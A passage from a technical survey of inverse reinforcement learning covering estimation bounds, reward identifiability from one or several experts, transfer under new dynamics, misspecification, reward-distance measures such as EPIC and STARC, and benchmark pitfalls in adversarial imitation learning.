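Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, which maximises the average log-probability of the observed actions minus a penalty on complex policies. Their data are a single trajectory of $N$ steps, so successive observations are dependent. The mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the state of the process depends little on where it started. If $\tau$ is 50, then 100,000 steps carry roughly as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

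Suppose every policy in the fitted class gives each action a probability of at least $\alpha$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat r-r_{\text{LS}}\|^2\;\lesssim\;\lambda^2\Big(2+\ln\frac1\alpha\Big)\Big[\Delta+\frac{C\,\tau}{N}\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest sum of KL divergence and penalty that the class can achieve, and $C$ grows with the complexity of the class and logarithmic terms. There is no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because removing a component from $\lambda\ln\hat\pi$ cannot enlarge the error already in it.

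The logarithm of $\alpha$ also suggests that GenPQR's bound is looser than necessary. GenPQR's proof converts a KL divergence into a squared error in $\ln\pi$ by multiplying it by $2/p_{\min}$, which is 200 when the rarest action has probability 0.01. Under the same assumptions, a factor of $2+\ln(1/p_{\min})$, here 6.6, is enough.

When the action values are only known to be smooth, learning is slower. With $d$ state variables, $A$ actions and smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives), the squared error falls as

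$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^2A\,\tau}{N}\Big)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

up to logarithms. With ten state variables and $\beta=2$, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. For rewards that are linear in known features, by contrast, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has squared errors that fall as $1/n$.

Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, but without $\tau$. This bound applies to rewards with one fixed $f$, whereas the least-squares $f$ changes with the policy, so it does not quite settle whether their estimator is the best possible for the reward it estimates.

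### A computable version

The bound above assumes an exact $f_{\text{LS}}$, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution. When both are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with $m$ basis functions, such as polynomials or splines. The minimisation then reduces to a system of linear equations.

These equations contain products of expectations over next states, so estimating them from demonstrations raises the same difficulty as IQ-Learn's squared penalty. The algorithm therefore tracks the inner expectations with auxiliary variables, which it updates in larger steps than it uses for the coefficients of $f$. It makes one pass through a second, independent demonstration of the same length.

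The error bound for this version adds three terms to the policy error. The first reflects the limited basis and shrinks as $m^{-\beta/d}$, and the second falls as $N^{-1/2}$ for a fixed basis. The third arises because the algorithm averages over actions using the estimated policy. It is multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 100 million at $\gamma=0.99$, and by the sixteenth power of the basis vector's maximum length. For sines and cosines, that length grows as $\sqrt m$, so doubling the basis multiplies its sixteenth power by 256. These constants are of little use for predicting how the algorithm would perform in practice, and the paper is entirely theoretical, so it has no experimental results to consult instead.

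States may be continuous, but the action set is finite. The bounds grow with the number of actions, so discretising each torque more and more finely does not extend them to continuous torques.

### Why the data cannot confirm the rule

GenPQR's normalisation selects exactly one reward for any policy that gives every action positive probability, whatever $\mu$ and $g$ the analyst chooses, so no demonstration can show that the normalisation is wrong. The least-squares rule has the same weakness.

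A stronger restriction on the reward can be tested, because some policies are inconsistent with it. Cao and colleagues show that a reward depending only on the state exists only if a set of linear equations has a solution, and there are usually far more equations than unknowns. If the two-state expert moved to state 1 with probability 0.71 from state 0 but 0.60 from state 1, no state-only reward would fit. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an expert who simply likes the action that leads to state 1, with $\theta=0$ and $w=0.9$, also passes.

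Belomestny and colleagues suggest another rule, which is to choose the compatible reward closest to a combination of selected features and report the remaining distance. In the two-state example, if the features include a constant, adding either an indicator for being in state 1 or an indicator for choosing to move there gives a distance of zero. With the first indicator, the rule recovers the true reward, and with the second it recovers the bonus. A large distance can indicate that the features are inadequate, but a small one does not identify which adequate set describes the expert.

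### Rare actions

Both approaches start from $\ln\pi$, and logarithms magnify errors in small probabilities. Suppose the data contain 1,000 visits to a state. The estimated log-probability has a standard error of about 0.03 for an action the expert takes half the time, and about 0.3 for an action taken 1% of the time. An action taken 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case its observed frequency is zero and implies a reward of minus infinity.

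Geng and colleagues suggest capping the probabilities, and the GenPQR experiments keep them between 0.01 and 0.99 before renormalising. This prevents infinite rewards but introduces a bias. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases $\ln\pi$ by 2.3, which makes an action the expert avoids look much less bad.

The theorems can understate this problem because they weight each error by how often the expert takes the action. An error of 2.3 on an action with probability 0.001 adds only 0.005 to the mean squared error. If a different policy took that action at every step, the same error would change its estimated value by 23 at $\gamma=0.9$. This applies even when comparing policies under fixed dynamics, where the choice of $f$ makes no difference.

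## Whether a recovered reward works under new dynamics

The two-state example shows how a reward can fail when the dynamics change. After the two actions swap destinations, an agent trained on the true reward still moves to state 1 with probability 0.711, while one trained on the equally compatible $\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)$ moves to state 0 with the same probability. Starting from state 0, the second agent collects a discounted reward of 2.6, compared with 6.4 for the first.

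Retraining in the original environment would not reveal this difference, because the reward $\ln\pi_E$ makes the old policy optimal in every environment. In general, two compatible rewards differ by a term $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]$, where the expectation is taken over the old transitions. Once the transitions change, this term no longer cancels.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, its optimal policy achieves a regularised return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, measured with the true reward. They had proved a year earlier that exact transfer to all dynamics requires knowing the reward up to an added constant. A single expert does not provide enough information for that unless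 the analyst restricts the reward, for example to depend only on the state.

### Actions the expert never takes

Recovering the reward even up to shaping requires a steep regulariser, one whose gradient becomes unbounded as an action's probability approaches zero. The gradient of the Shannon regulariser contains $\ln p$, so an action with a finite value always has nonzero probability. Every action then appears in a large enough set of demonstrations, and the action frequencies determine the differences between action values.

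The gradient of Tsallis entropy at $q=2$ stays finite when an action's probability is zero. The sparse four-armed expert plays the arms with probabilities 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so any reward up to −1.56 on an unused arm fits the demonstrations, provided the used arms keep their rewards of −0.89 and −0.22. Rewards of −1.56 and −100 on the first arm therefore fit equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. If the first arm also led to something worth 5 there, an agent that assigns the arm −1.56 would always play it, and an agent that assigns it −100 never would.

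Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that without a steep regulariser, two rewards that are close, up to shaping, still lead to similar performance. But the recovered reward is no longer guaranteed to be close to the true one, even if the expert looks nearly optimal under it. With finitely many actions, Tsallis entropy is steep for $q$ between 0 and 1 and not steep above 1. The paper's Tsallis results use $q=1/2$, so they do not apply to the values of 1.5 and 2 in the RAIRL and MD-AIRL experiments.

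### Two experts with the same reward

Observing a second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can remove the remaining ambiguity. In the two-state example, let $\theta$ be the reward for being in state 1 and $w$ a bonus for the action that originally led there. The first expert's log-odds for that action are $0.9\,\theta+w=0.9$. After the swap, the same action leads to state 0, so the second expert's log-odds are $-0.9\,\theta+w=-0.9$. The only solution to both equations is $\theta=1$ and $w=0$.

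Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general test. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Equating the two formulas gives one linear equation for each state-action pair:

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]=\lambda\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)-\lambda\ln\pi_1(a\mid s).$$

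With $S$ states there are $2S$ unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither expert's behaviour, so the matrix of coefficients has rank at most $2S-1$. The experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank equals $2S-1$. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition that was difficult to check.

The experts may also share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. If the second expert in the two-state example had a discount factor of 0.5 and the original dynamics, the second equation would be $0.5\,\theta+w=0.5$, which is again enough. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts with different discount factors suffice exactly when one expert would suffice if the reward were known to depend only on the state.

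No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state contains an exogenous variable, whose next value depends only on its current one. Examples are the weather, a share price for a small investor, and the colour of the square in the earlier chessboard example. A driver who gets a bonus on sunny days drives no differently because of it, so no demonstration can reveal the bonus. This ambiguity is harmless until a new environment gives the agent some control over the variable, as happened on the chessboard when the agent could stand still. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which any reward that fits two experts produces optimal behaviour in one particular third environment.

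If the reward is a combination of known features, a similar rank test applies, and fewer features make it easier to pass. Both tests require the transition probabilities. Using estimates of these can give the wrong result, because a tiny error in a matrix can change its rank.

### A negated reward that fits both experts

The rank condition also assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built a two-state example in which the condition holds but the recovered reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two starting states are equally likely.

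The first expert's actions have no effect on the next state, which is 0 with probability 0.75. The second expert reaches state 0 with probability 0.25, except that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises this to $0.25+\beta$. The matrix has the required rank for every positive $\beta$.

The negated reward fits the first expert perfectly, because that expert acts uniformly at random under either sign. The second expert has only slight control. With $\beta=0.1$, this expert should choose action 1 in state 0 with probability 52.4% under the true reward and 47.6% under the negated one. The mismatch reduces discounted regularised return by about 0.013, and an analyst would need around 450 visits to state 0 before the two percentages differed by two standard errors.

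The new dynamics give the agent full control in state 0, where action 0 stays and action 1 leads permanently to state 1. An agent with the true reward leaves with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent trained on the negated reward stays with probability 0.96, and its loss under the true reward is about 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper places the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.14.)

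### Principal angles

A rank test can only pass or fail, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced it with a measure of how different two environments are. For given dynamics, the terms $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]$ form a subspace of the reward space. One expert's demonstrations give no information about changes to the reward that lie in this subspace. With two experts, only changes that lie in both experts' subspaces remain undetermined. If the subspaces are nearly parallel, a large change to the reward can lie in one and still be close to the other.

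Principal angles measure this. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first principal angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

The second angle is 84° in the action-swap example, close to the maximum of 90°, and 3.8° in the counterexample with $\beta=0.1$. An analyst who knows the transition matrices can compute these angles with a singular value decomposition before collecting any demonstrations. Small errors in the estimated transitions change the angles only slightly, whereas they can change the rank substantially.

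### Two transfer theorems

The first theorem covers two experts. If each is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to all dynamics on the same states and actions, with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

Here $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle between the experts' dynamics. The constant $\eta$ measures how strongly the regulariser limits changes in behaviour, and $\sigma$ measures how much behaviour must change when the reward changes. The angle contributes a factor of 2.2 in the action-swap example and about 900 in the counterexample.

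The other constants are much larger. For the action-swap pair, with a temperature of 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and equally likely starting states, the Shannon bound allows a loss of about $3\times10^{18}$ times $\hat\varepsilon$. With Tsallis entropy at $q=1/2$, the constant is about $4\times10^{12}$. The Shannon constant grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a softmax expert's probability of taking a poor action can be exponentially small, and large changes in that action's reward then barely affect the data. Under the steep Tsallis entropy, the rarest action's probability falls only polynomially. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the results as sufficient conditions for the worst case.

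The second theorem covers a single expert and dynamics close to the original. The loss is at most

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics and $D$ is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. To see this in the two-state example, train an agent on $\ln\pi_E$ and let each action have the opposite of its old effect with some probability. A probability of 100% is the full swap.

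| Chance of the opposite effect | Largest principal angle | Discounted regularised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 0 |
| 10% | 6° | 0.03 |
| 25% | 18° | 0.22 |
| 50% | 42° | 0.92 |
| 100% | 84° | 3.80 |

Even a reward that only encodes the old policy works tolerably well when the dynamics change slightly. In the table, the loss is between 2 and 4 times $\sin^2\theta_{\max}$. Under the same assumptions as before, the theorem's multiplier is about 64,000. This is 640,000 in the table's units, because the theorem multiplies discounted returns by $1-\gamma$ and the table does not. The theorem correctly describes how the loss grows with the angle, but its multiplier is too large to give a usable estimate of the loss.

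### The multi-expert algorithm and the windy gridworld

To find a reward that suits all $K$ experts, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimise the sum of the experts' shortfalls. Each iteration has three steps:

1. In each expert's environment, train a policy that is nearly optimal for the current reward.
2. Sample trajectories from each policy and estimate its occupancy measure.
3. Lower the reward where the learners go more often than the experts, raise it where they go less often, and project the result back onto the set of allowed rewards.

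The algorithm returns the average of the rewards from all its iterations. With high probability, $256K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ iterations are enough to make all $K$ experts $\hat\varepsilon$-optimal under this average. For two experts and $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 102,400 iterations, each solving two reinforcement-learning problems. With 144 state-action pairs, the theorem also requires about 250,000 demonstrations from each expert for 95% confidence. The first transfer theorem would then multiply $\hat\varepsilon$ by its own constant.

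The experiment used a 6×6 grid with four actions. With probability $\beta$, wind pushed the agent one square further, north for one expert and east for the other. The values of $\beta$ were 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and each expert supplied between 1,000 and a million demonstrations of 100 steps. Ten random reward functions each assigned +1 or −1 to ten state-action pairs. The algorithm ran for 30,000 iterations with Shannon regularisation at a temperature of 0.3.

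Stronger wind made the two environments less alike, which increased the second principal angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then trained agents on the recovered rewards in two new environments, one with a full-strength south wind and one with no wind but with the four actions rotated. They report the results only as plots. In both environments, transfer improved as the angle grew. The effect was stronger with rotated actions, where any reward tied to action labels does badly. The recovered reward also came closer to the true one with more demonstrations.

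The main caveat is that the method needs a lot of data. A million demonstrations contain 100 million observed actions per expert, for a problem with 144 unknown rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, because the method is designed to match the expert's observed frequencies exactly, and they suggest using fewer reward parameters. The experiment is evidence that the angle matters in a small problem with perfectly regularised experts, but it does not test human demonstrators or a realistic environment.

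### Demonstrators who do not follow the model

These results all assume that the expert maximises the regularised objective. Suppose instead that the demonstrator in the two-state example values state 1 as before but has a habit that lowers the log-odds of the action leading there by 1.5. The demonstrator then moves to state 1 only 35% of the time. An analyst who fits a state-only reward infers $\theta=-0.67$, which fits the behaviour perfectly but has the wrong sign. More data from the same environment would make the analyst more confident without correcting the error.

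A second demonstrator with the same habit but swapped actions would let the analyst separate the preference from the habit, because the two sets of log-odds would give $\theta=1$ and $w=-1.5$. But a new agent trained on this reward would treat the habit as a preference, so the analyst would still have to decide whether to keep $w$.

Skalse and Abate (2022) began a systematic study of such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how large the errors can be. It removes shaping and scale from each reward, then measures the distance between the results. This distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The paper proves that maximum causal entropy IRL is guaranteed to infer a reward within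 a given distance of the true one only if the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward within that distance of the true one.

An incorrect entropy coefficient does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the reward. But any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, leads to a distance of at least 0.5 for some rewards in an unrestricted class. This corresponds to an angle of at least 60° between the standardised rewards.

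The two-state example shows how a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose the true reward has $\theta=100$ and $w=-89.1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the log-odds of moving to state 1 are $90-89.1=0.9$, so this expert behaves exactly like the original one. An analyst who assumes $\gamma=0.89$ concludes that $0.89\,\theta+w=0.9$. For the true reward that sum is $-0.1$, so at the assumed discount factor the inferred reward favours state 1 while the true reward favours state 0.

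This example depends on two large rewards that almost cancel. If the analyst knew that the reward depended only on the state, the same error would make $\theta$ about 1% too large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then satisfy the restriction.

They also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the entropy-regularised one, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. One reason is that experts can be nearly indifferent. The two-state expert moves to state 1 50.2% of the time with $\theta=0.01$ and 49.8% of the time with $\theta=-0.01$. These rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so their distance is 1, but mistaking one for the other reduces regularised return by only 0.0004 in the original environment. The distance does not depend on how strong the expert's preferences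 are, so the theorem is less worrying for experts with clear goals. The negated reward in the earlier counterexample shows that such a mistake can still cause a large loss of return when new dynamics give the agent more control.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a more favourable result by limiting how far the demonstrator departs from the model. If, for every reward in the class, a demonstrator's regularised return is within $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ of a perfectly regularised expert's, the guarantees hold with $\hat\varepsilon$ increased by $2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. More demonstrations cannot reduce this extra error, and the transfer theorem multiplies it by the same enormous constants.

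A third analysis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), combines ambiguity and misspecification in one framework and provides tools for deriving the same kind of conditions for new behavioural models. Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting learned rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of data and developing algorithms that tolerate errors in the model.

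### Continuous states and actions

The transfer theorems cover only finite problems. Their constants depend on the numbers of states and actions and on the lowest frequency with which any policy visits a state. In a continuous space, both numbers are infinite and the lowest frequency is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that their methods extend to continuous spaces, but that the analysis would be more intricate.

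*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides part of that extension. It proves for Shannon regularisation that one expert identifies a bounded reward up to shaping and up to changes on state-action pairs that the expert encounters with probability zero. The second exception can matter for transfer. If a drone always starts in a closed room, its demonstrations don't restrict the rewards outside. If the door is open in a new environment, the drone's behaviour beyond it depends on the rewards that the learning algorithm happened to assign there.

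When the reward is linear in known features, the same paper's formulas also help to predict transfer. The combinations of features that demonstrations cannot reveal are the same for every setting of the reward weights. An analyst with a simulator can therefore find them by studying a uniformly random policy, before any expert has acted. For the remaining combinations, a small error $\Delta$ in the weights costs about

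$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

in regularised return, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value under the dynamics in which the agent acts. Demonstrations control this quantity for the old dynamics. Replacing $H$ with its counterpart for the new dynamics shows which errors would become more costly.

In the counterexample with $\beta=0.1$, suppose the analyst knows that the reward is some multiple of the indicator for state 1 and learns the multiple from the second expert. If the multiple is close to zero, an error in it causes about 95 times as much loss under the new dynamics as under the old ones. Since the expected squared error falls as $1/n$, the analyst would need about 95 times as many demonstrations to keep the loss equally small under the new dynamics.

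## What benchmark scores show about a recovered reward

Researchers mostly test IRL algorithms in simulators whose true reward they know. They train an expert on that reward, give the algorithm only the expert's demonstrations, and use the hidden reward to score the result. There are four common measurements:

- the return that the learner, trained alongside the reward, earns under the true reward
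- the divergence of that learner's policy from the expert's
- the return of a new agent in the retraining test
- a distance between the recovered and true rewards that ignores shaping and scale

In the two-state example, suppose three methods imitate the expert perfectly. The first recovers the true reward, the second outputs the log-policy $\ln\pi_E$ as its reward, and the third, GAIL, ends with a constant reward. The returns below are discounted and start from state 0.

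| Measurement | True reward | Log-policy | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the original learner | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| KL divergence of that learner from the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return after retraining, same dynamics | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| Return after retraining, actions swapped | 6.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The learner's own return and its divergence from the expert do not show which reward it learned. Retraining a policy on the learned reward in the same environment reveals whether that reward is constant, but detecting a reward equal to the log-policy requires retraining under different dynamics.

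*IR³* (2026) shows the same gap between imitation and reward recovery in a language-model experiment. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without learning an explicit reward, matched the expert more closely than the paper's IRL method did, with a KL divergence of 0.018 against 0.024. DPO also earned more of the true reward.

Retraining an agent on a recovered reward can misjudge that reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward fails this test if the reinforcement-learning algorithm cannot optimise it. A bad reward can also pass. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent still goes to A, so the mistake appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C over B.

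The length of retraining can also affect the score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained agents on rewards corrected with human feedback. In a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used to learn the reward.

### EPIC: comparing rewards without training an agent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to avoid retraining. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward $R$ with a standard version:

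$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The analyst draws the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ independently from chosen distributions. Adding a shaping term to $R$ leaves $C(R)$ unchanged, because the expectations cancel it. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

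$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

In the two-state example, the true reward is 1 in state 1. The log-policy is, up to a constant, a bonus of 0.9 for the action that originally led there. With uniform sampling, the standardised true reward is 0.45 if the next state is 1 and −0.45 if it is 0. The standardised log-policy is 0.45 for the favoured action and −0.45 for the other. Under the original dynamics, the favoured action always leads to state 1, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. After the swap, it always leads to state 0, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. An analyst who took transitions only from the training environment would conclude that the log-policy was a perfect copy of the true reward.

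For finite problems, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proved that an agent optimal for $R_2$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

of the return under $R_1$. Here $K$ limits how much more often the two optimal policies make any transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound applies to unseen dynamics as well, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there. It is loose. If all eight combinations of state, action and next state are equally likely in the two-state example, the multiplier is about 905. No policy can lose more than 9 from state 0, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.01.

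They also tested AIRL in the point-mass maze that Fu and colleagues used. The distances below use transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, and the retraining scores are means over nine runs (higher is better).

| Reward | EPIC distance | Original learner | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.03 | | −5.5 | −6.3 |
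| Preference comparisons | 0.06 | | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own learners did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent could not learn from AIRL's rewards, even in the original maze. Fu and colleagues had reported a score of −8.82 for the state-only reward after the wall moved, so the result depends heavily on the implementation. The regression and preference methods learned from reward labels or comparisons instead of demonstrations, so the table does not show that they are better at the same task.

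How well EPIC distance detects a bad reward depends on the transitions used to compute it. One reward, designed to go undetected, matched the true reward everywhere except near a remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Computed on transitions from random behaviour, its EPIC distance was only 0.017, but agents trained on it scored about −30. Adding expert behaviour to the random behaviour raised the distance to 0.40.

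*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another problem with drawing $S$ and $S'$ independently. Many of the resulting transitions never occurred in training, and a learned reward can be badly wrong on them. The paper proposes DARD, which instead uses the environment's own transitions in the standardisation.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that also depend on the dynamics. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison". One member uses the value function $V^\pi$ of a fixed policy, such as the uniformly random one, to remove shaping:

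$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

It then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=\left\|\frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|}\right\|.$$

If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, it stays zero. With the Euclidean norm, the distance ranges from 0 to 2. In the two-state example, the distance from the true reward to the log-policy is 0 under the original dynamics and 2 after the swap. The distance from the true reward to a constant reward is 1 in both cases.

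A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order under the given dynamics. A Shannon expert's log-policy is therefore always at distance zero from the expert's true reward in the training environment, so testing whether a reward transfers requires computing the distance with the new environment's transitions.

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be ordinary expected returns under the two rewards. If $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

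$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. There is also a lower bound. Some pair of policies that meets the condition loses at least a fixed positive multiple of the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has no upper bound of this form. Its bound contains the size of the reward, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same.

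The STARC theorems cover finite state and action spaces. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the lost return was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates in continuous environments are noisier. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two continuous controls, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct value is zero. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with an additional target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but an analyst could not tell from an estimate of 0.9 alone whether a recovered reward was correct.

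Ignoring scale also hides differences in how regularised agents behave. Multiplying the two-state reward by 0.1 leaves both distances at zero, but it reduces how often a Shannon agent with temperature 1 moves to state 1 from 71% to 52%.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

IQ-Learn's bias at terminal states also affects adversarial methods. When a robot's episode ends with a fall, many implementations assign a value of zero to everything afterwards. GAIL's reward $-\ln(1-D)$ is always positive, so the agent gets more reward by staying upright, regardless of what the discriminator has learned. The alternative $\ln D$ is always negative, which favours ending the episode quickly.

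In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues measured this bias by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 throughout training. The agent received a reward of $\ln 2$ for every step and had no access to the demonstrations. On Hopper it still scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

The positive reward causes failures when the expert finishes quickly. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode, while a learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for entering the goal and zero for going back. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78, less than the 2.44 earned by the detour.

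AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problems with both positive and negative rewards by adding an explicit state for the time after an episode ends and learning its reward. Without this correction, the positive reward failed completely on tasks with a simulated robot arm, even with 600 human demonstrations.

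*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests for this bias. In both, the agent can continue or end the episode early. Every step earns 1 in the first test and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random on the second. A third implementation succeeded on the second test and failed on the first. Implementations of the same algorithm can therefore be biased in opposite directions.

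### Implementation choices and human demonstrators

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 choices. They used ten continuous-control tasks, five with MuJoCo robots and five with a simulated five-fingered hand, and each task had 11 demonstrations. For each option, they reported roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else.

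Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often worked as well as regularisers designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest robots, a discriminator with no regulariser could achieve excellent results. An unreported difference in preprocessing could explain why a new method beats an old one by a few per cent on these robots.

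Orsini and colleagues found that including AIRL's $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ term in the discriminator significantly reduced performance, mainly with SAC, and that AIRL's shaping term made little difference. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced both terms to recover transferable rewards, which the study did not measure. A researcher who chose a discriminator by imitation score alone would drop the parts intended for reward recovery.

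The best choices also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, and $-\ln(1-D)$ worked best with human ones. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as input usually helped with trained agents and hurt with humans. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. An exact match to these demonstrations may have been impossible, because people sometimes paused to think and their demonstrations varied in length, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that $-\ln(1-D)$ did better on the human data because the divergence it minimises is bounded.

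This is a particular concern for regularised IRL. The MuJoCo demonstrations in the study came from SAC agents, which approximately satisfy the main assumption of a Shannon-regularised method. Good scores on these demonstrations are therefore weak evidence that the method would recover a person's reward.

### Too few runs

Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds can give very different scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues, who found that comparisons based on five runs per game on a small-data Atari benchmark had a false-positive rate above 50%.

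A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 1.24 standard deviations to each side with five runs, and 2.48 with three. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) averages its MuJoCo results over three runs. *RIZE* uses five but shades only half a standard deviation, so its band is about 2.5 times narrower than a 95% interval. Its main plots also include only the top quarter of episode returns, so they show how well the agent can do but not how often it fails.

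### The standard tasks and shared code

Tasks with discrete actions range from gridworlds and CartPole to Atari games. Gridworlds are the best tasks for testing reward recovery because the analyst can calculate optimal policies and reward distances exactly. Atari games are too large for these exact calculations, and results on them also depend on the amount of data. IQ-Learn did well on three games with 20 demonstrations in its original paper, but *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) found that it performed poorly with a tenth of a one-life demonstration.

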